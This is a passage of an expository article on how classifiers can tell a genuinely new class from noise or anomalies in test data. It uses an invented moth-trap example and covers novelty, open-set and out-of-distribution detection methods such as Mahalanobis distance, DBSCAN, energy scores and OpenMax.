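# Telling a new class from noise when a classifier meets unfamiliar test data

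## What a trained classifier can meet in test data

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed list of classes. It learns from a training set, a collection of items that people have already labelled with the right class, and then classifies the unlabelled items in a test set. A known class is one with labelled examples in the training set. Some test items belong to no known class. They may come from a class that the training set lacked, or they may be noise, such as faulty measurements and stray extreme values. A missing class should be added to the list, but noise should not.

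Ordinary classifiers don't allow for new classes or noise. They make the closed-set assumption, that every test item belongs to a known class. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, express this statistically as the assumption that test items are independent draws from the same distribution as the training data. Denti, Cappozzo and Greselin (2020), in *A Two-Stage Bayesian Semiparametric Model for Novelty Detection with Robust Prior Information*, express it as a requirement that the labelled training items cover every subgroup in the population. Their example of a population where this requirement fails is an evolving ecosystem, where new species appear over time.

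Wildlife monitoring routinely breaks the assumption. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, a benchmark of moth photographs, cite an estimate that science has yet to describe 86 percent of land species. Of the roughly two million described species, only 65 percent have a record in the main public database of sightings. Many classifiers also learn only a regional checklist, so a well-documented species from elsewhere is as unfamiliar to them as an undiscovered one. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a classifier of stream insects that was about 90 percent accurate on its 54 classes. The United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a net dragged through a stream also collects small rocks, leaves and trash. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier until it could handle things outside those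 54 classes.

### Three moths and a light trap

Take a smaller case, with invented numbers. An ecologist trains a classifier on three moth species that come to a light trap, using one measurement, the length of the forewing. The species average 20, 26 and 32 mm, each with a standard deviation of 1 mm, so that about two thirds of the moths in a species lie within 1 mm of its average. The trap then runs for some years while the surroundings change. Among the catch are:

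- a typical member of the middle species, at 26.3 mm;
- an extreme member of the smallest species, at 17 mm (about one in 740 is that small or smaller);
- a damaged record, where somebody typed 2.6 instead of 26;
- a lone oddity, a moth with malformed wings 44 mm long;
- the first three members of a fourth species that has just reached the area, at 37.6, 38.1 and 38.4 mm.

Everything on the list after the first moth is an unfamiliar observation, meaning that it fits no known class well, whatever the reason. Only the last three moths belong to a new class, a group that shares a pattern absent from the training set. The typing slip and the malformed moth are anomalies, which form no class of their own. The 17 mm moth is harder to place because it looks unfamiliar but belongs to a known class.

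A closed-set classifier will name a species for all of them, often with great confidence. If it assumes bell-shaped distributions and equally common species, it assigns the 44 mm moth to the largest species with a probability within one part in 10<sup>39</sup> of 1. The moth lies 12 standard deviations from the largest species and 18 from the next, so the largest is by far the best match of the three. But the three probabilities have to add up to 1, so they only compare the known species with one another and don't measure whether any of them fits the moth.

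A new class often lies closer to the known classes than the fourth moth does at 38 mm. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their paper on *CUBE*, a method for recognising insects, point out that an unknown species may share wing shape, texture and colour with one known species, so the classifier confidently assigns it to that species. If the fourth moth averaged 31 mm, forewing length alone would hardly reveal that it was new. Broad training doesn't remove the problem either. Vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text, have seen a good part of the internet, but *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, notes that they still lean towards closed-set answers because they choose from a limited list of candidate names.

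### What researchers call the problem

At least five research areas deal with items that don't fit. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tried to organize them, roughly as follows.

| Name | What counts as familiar | What the method looks for | Does it also sort the known classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | A single idea of "normal", fixed in advance | Any departure from it | No |
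| Novelty detection | One or more training classes | Items from no training class | No |
| Open-set recognition | Several training classes | Items from no training class | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution detection | The training distribution, usually of several classes | Items from another distribution, in practice mostly other classes | Usually |
| Outlier detection | The majority of the data at hand | Items markedly unlike the rest | No |

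Papers use these terms less consistently than the scheme does. Yang and colleagues themselves say that people often use "anomaly detection" and "novelty detection" interchangeably, and that the difference is partly one of attitude, since anomalies tend to be errors or fraud to remove, whereas novelties are material to learn from. *TAD-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for finding odd texts, instead goes by the training data, and counts a task as closer to novelty detection if those data contain only normal examples, even where earlier papers called it anomaly detection. Salehi and colleagues draw a similar line, treat novelty detection as open-set recognition with one known class, and complain that authors still misuse the names.

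Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differ mainly in how researchers build their tests. Dietterich gives the standard illustration. For an out-of-distribution test, researchers train a classifier on handwritten digits and then add pictures of clothing to the test data. For an open-set test, they train it on the digits 1 to 5 and then test it on all ten digits. The open-set test is usually harder because the unfamiliar items come from the same source as the familiar ones and look much like them. It is also far closer to real use, since a machine that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing.

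The terminology is also changing. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, found no paper on open-set recognition with vision-language models at the leading conferences and journals up to June 2024, and concluded that out-of-distribution detection had absorbed the field. They also report that, with these models, the definition has changed so that an item is out-of-distribution if it matches none of the class names the user supplied, even if the model saw it many times in training. In work on tools for biologists, however, both Chen and colleagues and Tan and colleagues still use the term open-set recognition.

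All five names are a problem for the moth trap because the basic task they describe only decides whether an item fits. Dietterich defines an anomaly as a data point from a different process than the one behind the normal data, which covers both the typing slip and the fourth species. Yang and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They divide anomaly detection into "sensory", where the object is the right sort of thing but looks different on the surface, and "semantic", where it is a different sort of thing. A paper's definitions may show whether its method can tell a new class from noise, but its title won't.

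### One item at a time, or all of them together

Grouping methods by how they process test data is more useful than grouping them by name. Inductive methods learn a fixed rule from the training set and apply it to each test item separately. Transductive methods take in the whole collection of observations before judging any of them. In the scheme of Yang and colleagues, outlier detection is the only transductive area of the five. Novelty discovery, a neighbouring task, is also transductive. It searches an unlabelled collection for new categories, which may make up most of the collection.

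An inductive method typically computes an unfamiliarity score, which measures how badly one observation fits the known classes, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. This suits a camera that must answer at once. But the 38.1 mm moth would get the same score if the other two newcomers had not been caught. A method that uses the whole catch can detect that three moths lie within a millimetre of one another in a range where the known species almost never fall, while the 44 mm moth is isolated.

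The gain depends on the test data containing several examples of the same new class. As a realistic trial, Chen and colleagues photographed moths on Barro Colorado Island in Panama and got 197 images of 133 species that were missing from the training set, or about one and a half images per species. Many of these species appear only once, so in this data they look like isolated outliers.

### Three basic tools

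**The Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an observation lies from the centre of a class, in units that respect the shape of the class. For an observation $x$, a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a table of how much each measurement varies, and how the measurements vary together), it is

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

Many authors, Dietterich among them, leave out the square root, which doesn't alter the ranking.

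With one measurement, the Mahalanobis distance is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. It is more useful with two or more. Suppose the ecologist also records wing width, which in the smallest species averages 10 mm with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. Long wings tend to be wide, with a correlation of 0.8. One moth measures 21.5 by 10.75 mm and another 21.5 by 9.25 mm. Both are 1.68 mm from the average moth in a straight line on the graph, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.6 and 4.7. The first moth is simply large, while the second is long and narrow, a combination that almost never occurs in the species. If the species follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, 29 percent of its members lie further out than the first moth, and about one in 77,000 lies at least as far out as the second.

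**A mixture model** treats the data as drawn from several distributions, called components, each with its own share. If the components are Gaussian, the density at $x$ is

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\phi(x\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where $\phi$ is the Gaussian density, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of component $k$, and the shares $\pi_k$ add up to 1. For the moths, $K$ is 3. Fitting the model means finding shares, means and covariances under which the observed data are probable. To get the probability that a given moth came from component $k$, divide that component's term by the whole sum.

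This calculation went wrong for the 44 mm moth, and the fairly obvious remedy is to add a term to the formula. Denti and colleagues model the test set as the known Gaussian classes plus one more component for everything that comes from no known class. That component's share, $\pi_0$, is the unseen share. Nobody can say beforehand what the extra component should look like, so they build it as a mixture too, with no fixed number of parts. The model can now assign a moth that fits none of the three species to this component. Because the model is fitted to the whole test set, the unfamiliar moths also help to shape the component.

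**Density-based clustering** starts from the observations and needs no classes at all. A cluster is a group of observations that an algorithm puts together because they are alike, and here "alike" means closely packed. The best-known version, DBSCAN, comes from Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*. The user picks a radius $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of points $m$. A point $p$ is a core point if

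$$\bigl|\{\,q : \operatorname{dist}(p,q)\le\varepsilon\,\}\bigr|\ \ge\ m,$$

that is, if at least $m$ points, counting $p$ itself, lie within the radius. Core points within reach of each other join the same cluster, and so do the points around them. Whatever remains is noise. The clusters can have any shape, and the user needn't say how many there are.

With a radius of 1 mm and a minimum of 3, the three newcomers form a cluster, while the malformed moth and the 2.6 mm record come out as noise. With a minimum of 4, the newcomers also come out as noise, although the moths themselves haven't changed. The algorithm's "noise" label means only that a point lies in a sparse region, and the user's two settings determine what counts as sparse.

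### What a wrong call costs

A classifier can miss a new class by assigning its members to a known class or by discarding them as noise. Hsieh and Li (2026), in *From Numerical Taxonomy to Classifier Modeling*, show how easily the first error can happen even when accuracy is high. Their classifier identifies five species of Taiwanese cicada from 20 body measurements with 96.57 percent accuracy. They left out each species in turn, retrained the classifier on the other four, and checked whether it would reject the missing one. The test used a cutoff on Mahalanobis distance, set so that about 95 percent of known specimens would pass.

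The classifier rejected two of the omitted species every time, a third 92 percent of the time, and the remaining two 35 and 21.1 percent of the time. It therefore misidentified nearly four in five specimens of the worst case, *Euterpnosia alpina*, as some other cicada, with no warning. The samples are small (nine specimens of *E. alpina*, with an interval of 0 to 45.5 percent for its rejection rate), but the gap between species is too wide for sample size to explain. In a survey, such an error inflates the count of one species and hides another. If the hidden species is invasive, the delay in detecting it may be the most costly consequence.

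The opposite error is to announce a class that doesn't exist. Refuting it takes an expert's time, and if nobody does, the false class may enter the next training set and have new examples assigned to it. Hsieh and Li caution that rejecting a specimen shows a lack of support for any name on the list but does not establish a new species.

False alarms supply many images for such classes, because known classes are usually much more common. On the Barro Colorado images, Tan and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 16.1 percent at the threshold that detects 95 percent of the unknown species, the best result among the methods they compared. The benchmark's test set for that region has 18,163 images of known species, so a user would get about 2,900 false alarms along with 187 real finds. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but lose some of the finds. Dietterich considers the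 false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection the most relevant measure for safety. That treats a miss as worse than the extra checking, which might well be the wrong priority for a museum with only one moth specialist.

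## What makes a group a new class and not noise

Researchers define "new class" and "noise" in conflicting ways, so whether an unfamiliar observation is one or the other depends partly on the definitions used. Some definitions refer only to patterns in the data, while others depend on where the data came from or how the user should respond to them.

### The competing definitions

Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy (2020), in *Anomaly and Novelty detection for robust semi-supervised learning*, define a novelty, their word for a new class, as a group of test observations with a common pattern that the training set lacked. They define anomalies as noisy units that obscure the relation between the measurements and the classes. An anomaly can be attribute noise (unusual values), such as the typing slip in the moth records, or label noise (a wrong class label), such as a training specimen of the smallest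 species filed under the middle one. The test set has no labels, so only attribute noise can occur there.

Denti and colleagues keep this contrast between a new class, which displays a "common, specific pattern", and an anomaly, which is a test observation that one can regard as noise. They think the difference is usually apparent in practice but admit that it is sometimes "vague and somewhat philosophical". In their example of an evolving ecosystem, a species that has only just appeared may look like noise in an early sample and emerge as a class in a later, larger one.

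*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that some researchers distinguish three kinds of unusual data by the process that generated them. An anomaly comes from a different distribution than the normal data, an outlier is a rare draw from the same distribution as the normal data, and a novelty comes from a new region of that distribution as it changes over time. If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of the rare LaPerm breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. The review then drops the distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same.

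"Outlier" has an older, nearly opposite meaning. *Outlier Detection as Instance Selection Method for Feature Selection* (2021) quotes a definition of outliers as observations that deviate so much from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced them. This definition fits the dog but not the LaPerm.

*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark set in a modified version of Minecraft, defines a novelty as something that requires revising the model, and an outlier as a rare event that the existing model already allows for. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) also defines novelty relative to a particular system, since one system may already know an object that another has never seen. It gives the example of a chief executive's salary, which is an outlier among a company's salaries but isn't novel, because everyone knows that such salaries exist.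 It also says that anomalies can be one-off events, which may not give rise to a new class.

In *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) distinguish novelties from anomalies by how closely they resemble the known classes. For a classifier of dog breeds, an unseen breed is a novelty. Anomalies are unrelated things, such as background patches, random noise or pictures from another domain. One of their examples is a collection of house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Masana and colleagues call the house numbers anomalies, although they share enough of a pattern to be one or more new classes under the definition of Cappozzo and colleagues.

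Yang and colleagues express their split between semantic and sensory anomalies as two kinds of change in the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input, such as a photograph, and $Y$ is its class. In a semantic shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X)$ changes with it, while in a covariate shift only $P(X)$ changes. A fourth moth species causes a semantic shift. A new camera that tints every photograph blue causes a covariate shift, and a good classifier should still name the moths. Yet the tinted photographs are a group of test observations with a common pattern that was absent from training, so the definition of Cappozzo and colleagues, read literally, makes them a new class even though they show known species.

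### "Outlier" has no rigorous definition

It is easy to define an unfamiliar observation exactly. Ruff and colleagues take the density of the normal data, $p^{+}$, and collect every point where it is no higher than some threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{A}=\{x : p^{+}(x)\le\tau\}.$$

But this set mixes new classes with noise. The hard part is separating them, and there are no exact definitions for doing so. Denti and colleagues cite the statistician Gunter Ritter for the point that "outlier" has no rigorous mathematical definition. Gallegos and Ritter (2005) had already made this point in *A Robust Method for Cluster Analysis*, adding that "cluster" has no clear definition either, but that both concepts are still useful.

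Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, knows of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster. He lists five criteria that people might use, and they disagree about the three newcomers at about 38 mm:

- A cluster needs a minimum size. As with DBSCAN, the verdict on the newcomers depends on the number the user picks. (The size rule, which calls a large enough cluster a new class, builds on this criterion.)
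- Groups in sparse regions are outliers. Next to hundreds of moths from each known species, three moths are sparse, so they fail.
- Groups without a bell-shaped distribution are outliers. Nobody can judge the shape of a distribution from three values.
- Outliers lie further from the clusters than the clusters lie from one another. The newcomers are about 6 mm from the largest species, which is also the gap between the known species, so they look like a cluster. But by this criterion a very distinctive species would be an outlier because it is distinctive.
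- Everything belongs to some cluster, if necessary a cluster of one. The newcomers pass, and so do the malformed moth and the typing slip.

Hennig concludes that the distinction is a matter of interpretation, and that no automatic method can make it from the data alone.

### The argument from likeness

Methods still have to draw the line somewhere. Most of them rely on an argument that papers rarely spell out:

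1. Members of a new class have a common source.
2. A common source makes them alike.
3. Noise has no common source, so it is scattered.
4. Therefore, likeness among unfamiliar observations is evidence of a new class.

Sometimes the common source is known beforehand. Vinokurov and Weinshall (2016), in *Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels*, imagine a biologist whose sample comes from a single colony of bacteria, so she only has to decide whether the strain is known or new. The ecologist at the light trap also has to infer the common source from the likeness. That inference needs premise 3, because likeness would prove little if noise produced it just as often.

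Gallegos and Ritter offer a precise version of premise 3 in what they call the spurious-outliers model. Each observation $X_i$ follows

$$X_i\sim\begin{cases}N(\mu_j,\Sigma) & \text{if it belongs to cluster } j,\\ g_{\psi_i} & \text{if it is an outlier.}\end{cases}$$

Members of a cluster share the mean $\mu_j$, whereas each outlier has its own parameter $\psi_i$ and so can come from its own population. The model also allows all the outliers to come from one population, so they need not be scattered. Ruff and colleagues find that several well-known detection methods implicitly make a related assumption, that anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere in the range of possible data. They call such assumptions critical and note that the literature often leaves them unstated.

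With that assumption, we can calculate how strong the evidence from the moths is. Suppose noise is equally likely to produce any wing length from 0 to 60 mm. Three noisy values then fall within 0.8 mm of one another, as the newcomers do, about once in 1,900 tries. Three moths from one species with a standard deviation of 1 mm do so about once in six. The newcomers' closeness is therefore about 300 times as probable if they share a source as if they are noise. A fair test should also allow for the choice of these three from six unfamiliar observations, which contain 20 possible trios. The chance that six scattered values include a trio this tight is still only about 1 in 95. However, the calculation depends on premise 3, and it would be invalid if a jammed calliper kept returning 38 mm.

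Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion is too strong. Similarity is evidence of a common source, but that source may be a known class. In a catch of 10,000 moths from the smallest species, the ecologist should expect 13 or 14 with wings of 17 mm or less, about 11 of them between 16.5 and 17 mm. These moths are unfamiliar, alike and from one source, but they are ordinary members of a known species. Unlike the newcomers, they aren't separated from the known classes by a gap, so the argument must also require one.

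### Three hard cases

The definitions lead to different results for the first moth of the fourth species if it arrives alone, for the 17 mm moth, and for fifty jars of honey that a producer diluted with a syrup unknown to the food inspector.

| Definition | First moth, alone | 17 mm moth | Fifty diluted jars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cappozzo and colleagues | Not yet a new class | Anomaly, if an unusual value is enough | New class |
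| Feeney and colleagues | New class, if the model needs revising | Outlier | New class, if the model needs revising |
| Masana and colleagues | New class | Known class | New class, since the contents still resemble honey |
| Ruff and colleagues | Novelty or anomaly, depending on what "normal" covers | Outlier | Group anomaly |
| Liu and colleagues | Depends on whether more arrive | Outlier, but not novel | New class |

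The lone moth is a problem for any definition that requires a group, because its status changes when others of its species arrive, even though the moth stays the same. Denti and colleagues write that an observer may mistake a "real novelty" for noise at an early stage, which makes sense only if the species was already a new class before its pattern was visible. Hennig also accepts that a cluster of one isn't necessarily invalid. The argument from likeness can't help here, because there are no others of the moth's kind to compare it with.

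Taxonomists often have to decide whether a single specimen represents a new species. *Singleton-based species names and fungal rarity* cites an estimate that about 30 percent of described invertebrate species rest on single specimens, which the international code for naming animals permits. It also cites a study of scarab beetles in Sri Lanka in which 27 of the species that researchers had separated by appearance had one specimen each. Only 14 of those were also singletons when sorted by DNA, so whether an animal is a singleton can depend on what researchers measure.

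A lone specimen that looks new may instead be damaged, malformed, at a particular stage in its life cycle or an extreme variant of a known species, according to *The Taxonomic Significance of Species That Have Only Been Observed Once*, which concerns a group of single-celled plankton. *Species descriptions in myxomycetes*, on slime moulds, therefore advises against naming a species from one specimen without molecular support. *How to describe a cryptic species?*, however, names five species of sea slug from the DNA of one individual each. It estimates that they separated from their nearest relatives 54 to 83 million years ago, and argues that no sample size is objectively large enough to cover the variation within a species. Both positions allow a species to be named from one specimen if independent evidence puts it well outside the known species, but forewing length alone is much weaker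 evidence.

Cappozzo and colleagues describe attribute noise as erroneous measurement in one place and as unusual values in another. The 17 mm moth fits only the second description, because its wing is unusual but the ecologist measured it correctly. Feeney and colleagues handle this better, since a model that predicts one such moth in 740 needs no revision when one turns up.

Their solution is harder to apply when the known class is broad. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) calls a Falabella, a very small breed, an outlier among horses, and a new breed of horse a novelty. A classifier whose training set contained neither breed can't tell from a photograph which is merely rare and which is new. If its task is to name breeds, both need to be added to its list.

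Cappozzo and colleagues use food fraud as an example. A diluted jar of honey labelled "pure" in the training set is label noise, while jars with an unidentified adulterant in the test set may form a new class. The same honey is therefore noise or a class depending on whether someone has already labelled it. Ruff and colleagues would call the fifty jars a group anomaly even knowing that they came from a common source, as they do a cluster of similar attacks on a computer network. For Yang and colleagues, the classification would depend on the classifier's task. If it sorts honey by purity, the diluted jars belong to a different class, but if it sorts by flower, diluted acacia honey is still acacia honey with an altered composition. The producer's intention makes no difference under any of these definitions, because a faulty valve that let the same syrup into fifty jars would produce the same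 data.

### A fact about the source, or about the user's purpose?

These disagreements suggest that what counts as a new class may depend on the user's needs as much as on the world. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes realist aims in clustering, where researchers want to discover real structure, from constructive aims, where they divide the data for practical reasons. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) calls these "finding groups" and "constructing groups". The members of a found group should have something meaningful in common beyond their measured values.

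One reason to define a new class by its source is that people can be wrong about new classes and later find out. If the three newcomers turn out to be badly preserved members of the largest species, the ecologist made a mistake, whatever the purpose of the survey. A real source also supports predictions about traits nobody has measured yet. If one of the newcomers lays its eggs on oak, the others probably do too. Vinokurov and Weinshall take this side when they write that members of a missing class are neither anomalous nor outliers, since that describes the observations themselves rather than anyone's purpose.

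The argument for defining classes by purpose is that the same data usually contain many real groupings. Hennig points out that animals form clusters at the level of the subspecies, the species and the genus, so a biologist has to say which level is of interest. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) describes a classifier that has learned to label dogs and chickens "animal" and is then shown a tiger. The tiger is new, but it can join the existing class. Known classes can also influence which new ones an algorithm finds. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) illustrates this with unlabelled pictures of mushrooms. An algorithm that has learned "strawberry" may group the red mushrooms together, while one that has learned umbrella-shaped objects may group the mushrooms by shape.

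Which new things matter also depends on the system's purpose. Liu and colleagues describe a hotel robot that greets guests. It should learn the face of a new guest but ignore a stranger without luggage, though both are equally new to it. In Feeney and colleagues' benchmark, a game-playing agent builds a pogo stick, and 51 of the object types they inserted neither help nor hinder it. A vision system should learn to recognise those objects, but the agent can carry on as before.

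Each side is right about a different question. The fifty jars either share a source or don't, regardless of what an inspector hopes to find. But someone has to decide whether that source should get its own class. A fraud inspector would add a class for the syrup, while somebody mapping which flowers bees visit would discard the jars as contaminated. The argument from likeness only helps establish whether the jars share a source, so a method that reports a new class also relies on a decision to add one, usually made through a default setting.

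*Robustness and Outliers* accordingly treats small "clusters of outliers" as acceptable in some applications and useless in others. Yang and colleagues similarly say that the definition of "normal" should reflect the real task. But *Onset of a conceptual outline map* acknowledges that users' intentions can introduce bias. For example, an ecologist who hopes to announce a new species could look at the three moths and then set the minimum cluster size at three. Hennig's 2015 paper recommends that researchers be open about which kind of group they are looking for. For the ecologist, that would mean writing down the minimum before emptying the trap.

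## What a score for a single observation can tell

The argument from likeness needs a group of observations, but most detectors judge each observation separately and flag it if its unfamiliarity score is too high. This can be a decent way to find observations that don't fit, but it is a poor way to learn why, because a damaged observation and one from a new class can score equally high.

### Four scores

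Image detectors usually build on a trained neural network. For each input $x$, the network computes a feature vector $z$, a list of numbers that summarises the input. From $z$ it computes a logit $f_c$, a raw measure of support, for each known class $c$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

The simplest score uses only the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that it tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones. Turned round so that a high score means unfamiliar, it is

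$$u(x)=1-\max_c\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The probabilities only compare the known classes with one another, the same weakness that made the 44 mm moth look like a safe identification.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to skip the division and use the size of the logits themselves:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a scaling constant that one can set to 1. A high energy means that no class has much support. In one of their examples, a picture from a known class and a picture of a house number have maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They also compared the two scores on six collections of unfamiliar images, using a classifier for ten kinds of object. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of known images, the share of unfamiliar images that slipped through fell from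 51 to 33 percent on average.

Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same amount to every logit of an input changes its energy but not its class probabilities. How well energy works therefore depends on which logits training happens to produce. For the moths, the logits $-(x-\mu_c)^2/2$ and $\mu_c x-\mu_c^2/2$ produce identical probabilities. With the first set, energy rises as a moth gets further from the known species. With the second, a 38.1 mm newcomer has an energy of −707 and a typical moth of the middle species has −346, so the newcomer looks more familiar.

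Other scores use the feature vector. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) takes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

$$M(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c),$$

with a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them. This implicitly treats each class as a Gaussian cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids any assumption about shape by measuring the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training examples, $z_{(k)}$:

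$$r_k(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

### OpenMax adds an "unknown" class

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, wanted a classifier that could answer "unknown". Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step and works on the logits, which they call activations. It first averages the activations of the correctly classified training examples in each class, and measures how far each example lies from its class average. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the largest of those distances. The choice comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. The fitted curve for class $c$ is

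$$W_c(d)=1-\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_c}{\lambda_c}\right)^{\kappa_c}\right]\quad\text{for } d>\tau_c,$$

where $\tau_c$, $\lambda_c$ and $\kappa_c$ set its starting point, scale and shape. $W_c(d)$ is close to 0 for a distance that is ordinary for the class as a whole, around one half for a distance typical of its most extreme members, and close to 1 for a distance beyond nearly all of them.

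The second stage, which *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) calls essential, uses these values to recalibrate the activations. If the test input lies at distance $d_c$ from the average of class $c$, then

$$\hat f_c=f_c\,\bigl(1-w_cW_c(d_c)\bigr),\qquad \hat f_0=\sum_c f_c\,w_cW_c(d_c).$$

The weight $w_c$ is largest for the class with the highest activation, smaller for the runners-up and zero for the rest. Suppose an image has an activation of 10 for "hammerhead shark", with a weight of 1 and $W_c=0.9$. OpenMax reduces the hammerhead activation to 1 and moves the other 9 to the unknown class, class 0. A softmax over all the classes, including class 0, gives the final probabilities.

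Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on real photographs from classes missing in training, such as rocks that the original network had labelled as baseballs. They also tested it on "fooling" images, artificial patterns that people find meaningless but that a network classifies with high confidence. OpenMax generally rejects both, as intended, but it puts them in the same "unknown" class, so someone looking for new classes would still have to separate the rocks from the patterns. Bendale and Boult also warn that an unfamiliar shark may lie too close to a known one for the distance to reveal it, so they still reject inputs whose best probability is low.

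### Setting the threshold

People usually choose a threshold that accepts a high fraction of known-class data, often 95 percent. This requires no unfamiliar examples, which helps because nobody has a representative sample of them. For the moths, it means flagging anything more than 1.96 mm from the nearest species average.

The rule fixes the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. It would flag nearly every member of a new species that averages 38 mm, but only 17 percent of one that averages 31 mm. Bendale and Boult likewise say that an absolute threshold is hard to calibrate because it depends on the unknown classes.

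The rule also relies on correct training labels. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025) tested what happens when some labels are wrong. They used BCOPS, an algorithm that lists every known class to which an observation could plausibly belong. The list should contain the true class at least 95 percent of the time, and if it is empty, the algorithm abstains. The paper uses "outlier" for a test observation whose class is missing from the training set, so the abstention rate on outliers measures how often BCOPS detects new classes.

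They randomly changed training labels in two simulated data sets and a collection of handwritten digits. For the digits, they trained on about 36,000 images of 0 to 5 and tested on 10,000 images of 0 to 9. In all three experiments, abstention on the missing classes fell markedly as label noise rose to 10 percent, then recovered as the noise increased further. The lists for known classes stayed about as reliable as guaranteed, though in the simulation with two classes this held only up to about 40 percent noise. Checking only that guarantee would therefore not reveal that the algorithm had become worse at detecting new classes.

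The moth example suggests one reason for the initial drop. Suppose that one in 15 training moths labelled as the largest species belongs to the other two species, in equal numbers. A rule that accepts 95 percent of the moths with that label must then accept some of the mislabelled ones, so it accepts moths up to about 6 mm from the true average instead of about 2 mm. The newcomer at 37.6 mm then passes as a known moth. This doesn't explain the recovery. Barreto de Farias and de Castro attribute the recovery in the two-class simulation to the labels swapping at high noise levels, but they give no reason for it in the other two experiments.

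### Two moths with the same score

Suppose a moth of the smallest species loses the tip of a wing, and its forewing measures 13.9 mm. The first member of the fourth species arrives the same night, at 38.1 mm. Each is 6.1 mm from the nearest species average, 12.1 mm from the next and 18.1 mm from the last. With the logits $-(x-\mu_c)^2/2$, they get these scores:

| Score | Typical moth, 26.3 mm | Broken wing, 13.9 mm | First newcomer, 38.1 mm |
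|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − maximum probability | 9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−24</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−24</sup> |
| Energy | 0.05 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.09 | 37.2 | 37.2 |

The two moths' nearest-neighbour distances would also be about equal if the training samples were equally large, and OpenMax would treat the moths alike if its fitted curves were the same for each species. The maximum probability wrongly rates both as more familiar than the typical moth. Energy and Mahalanobis distance correctly rate both as unusual, but any threshold that flags the moth from the new species also flags the one with the broken wing.

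The ecologist could still separate these two by their measurements, since one is very short and the other very long. But a new species might also be small, and an error can also produce the same measurement as a new species. If somebody swaps two digits and types 38.1 for a moth of the largest species that measured 31.8, its record is identical to the newcomer's, and no calculation on that one number can separate them.

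Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For an unfamiliar observation $x$, the odds that it comes from a new class and not from noise are

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{noise}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{new})\;p(x\mid\text{new})}{P(\text{noise})\;p(x\mid\text{noise})}.$$

The scores measure only how $x$ relates to the known classes, so they don't estimate any of the four terms on the right. Similarly, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect model of the known data isn't enough for the easier task of telling known from unfamiliar inputs, because the right decision also depends on how probable the input is under the alternative.

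### Tests on new classes and changed images

Real detectors work with thousands of features, so exact ties like the one between the moths may be rare. Experiments are needed to find out whether detectors confuse new classes with damage in practice. Until recently, many experiments couldn't settle this because their new-class images also differed from the training images in style or source. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detector, notes that this extra difference makes the unfamiliar images easier to spot.

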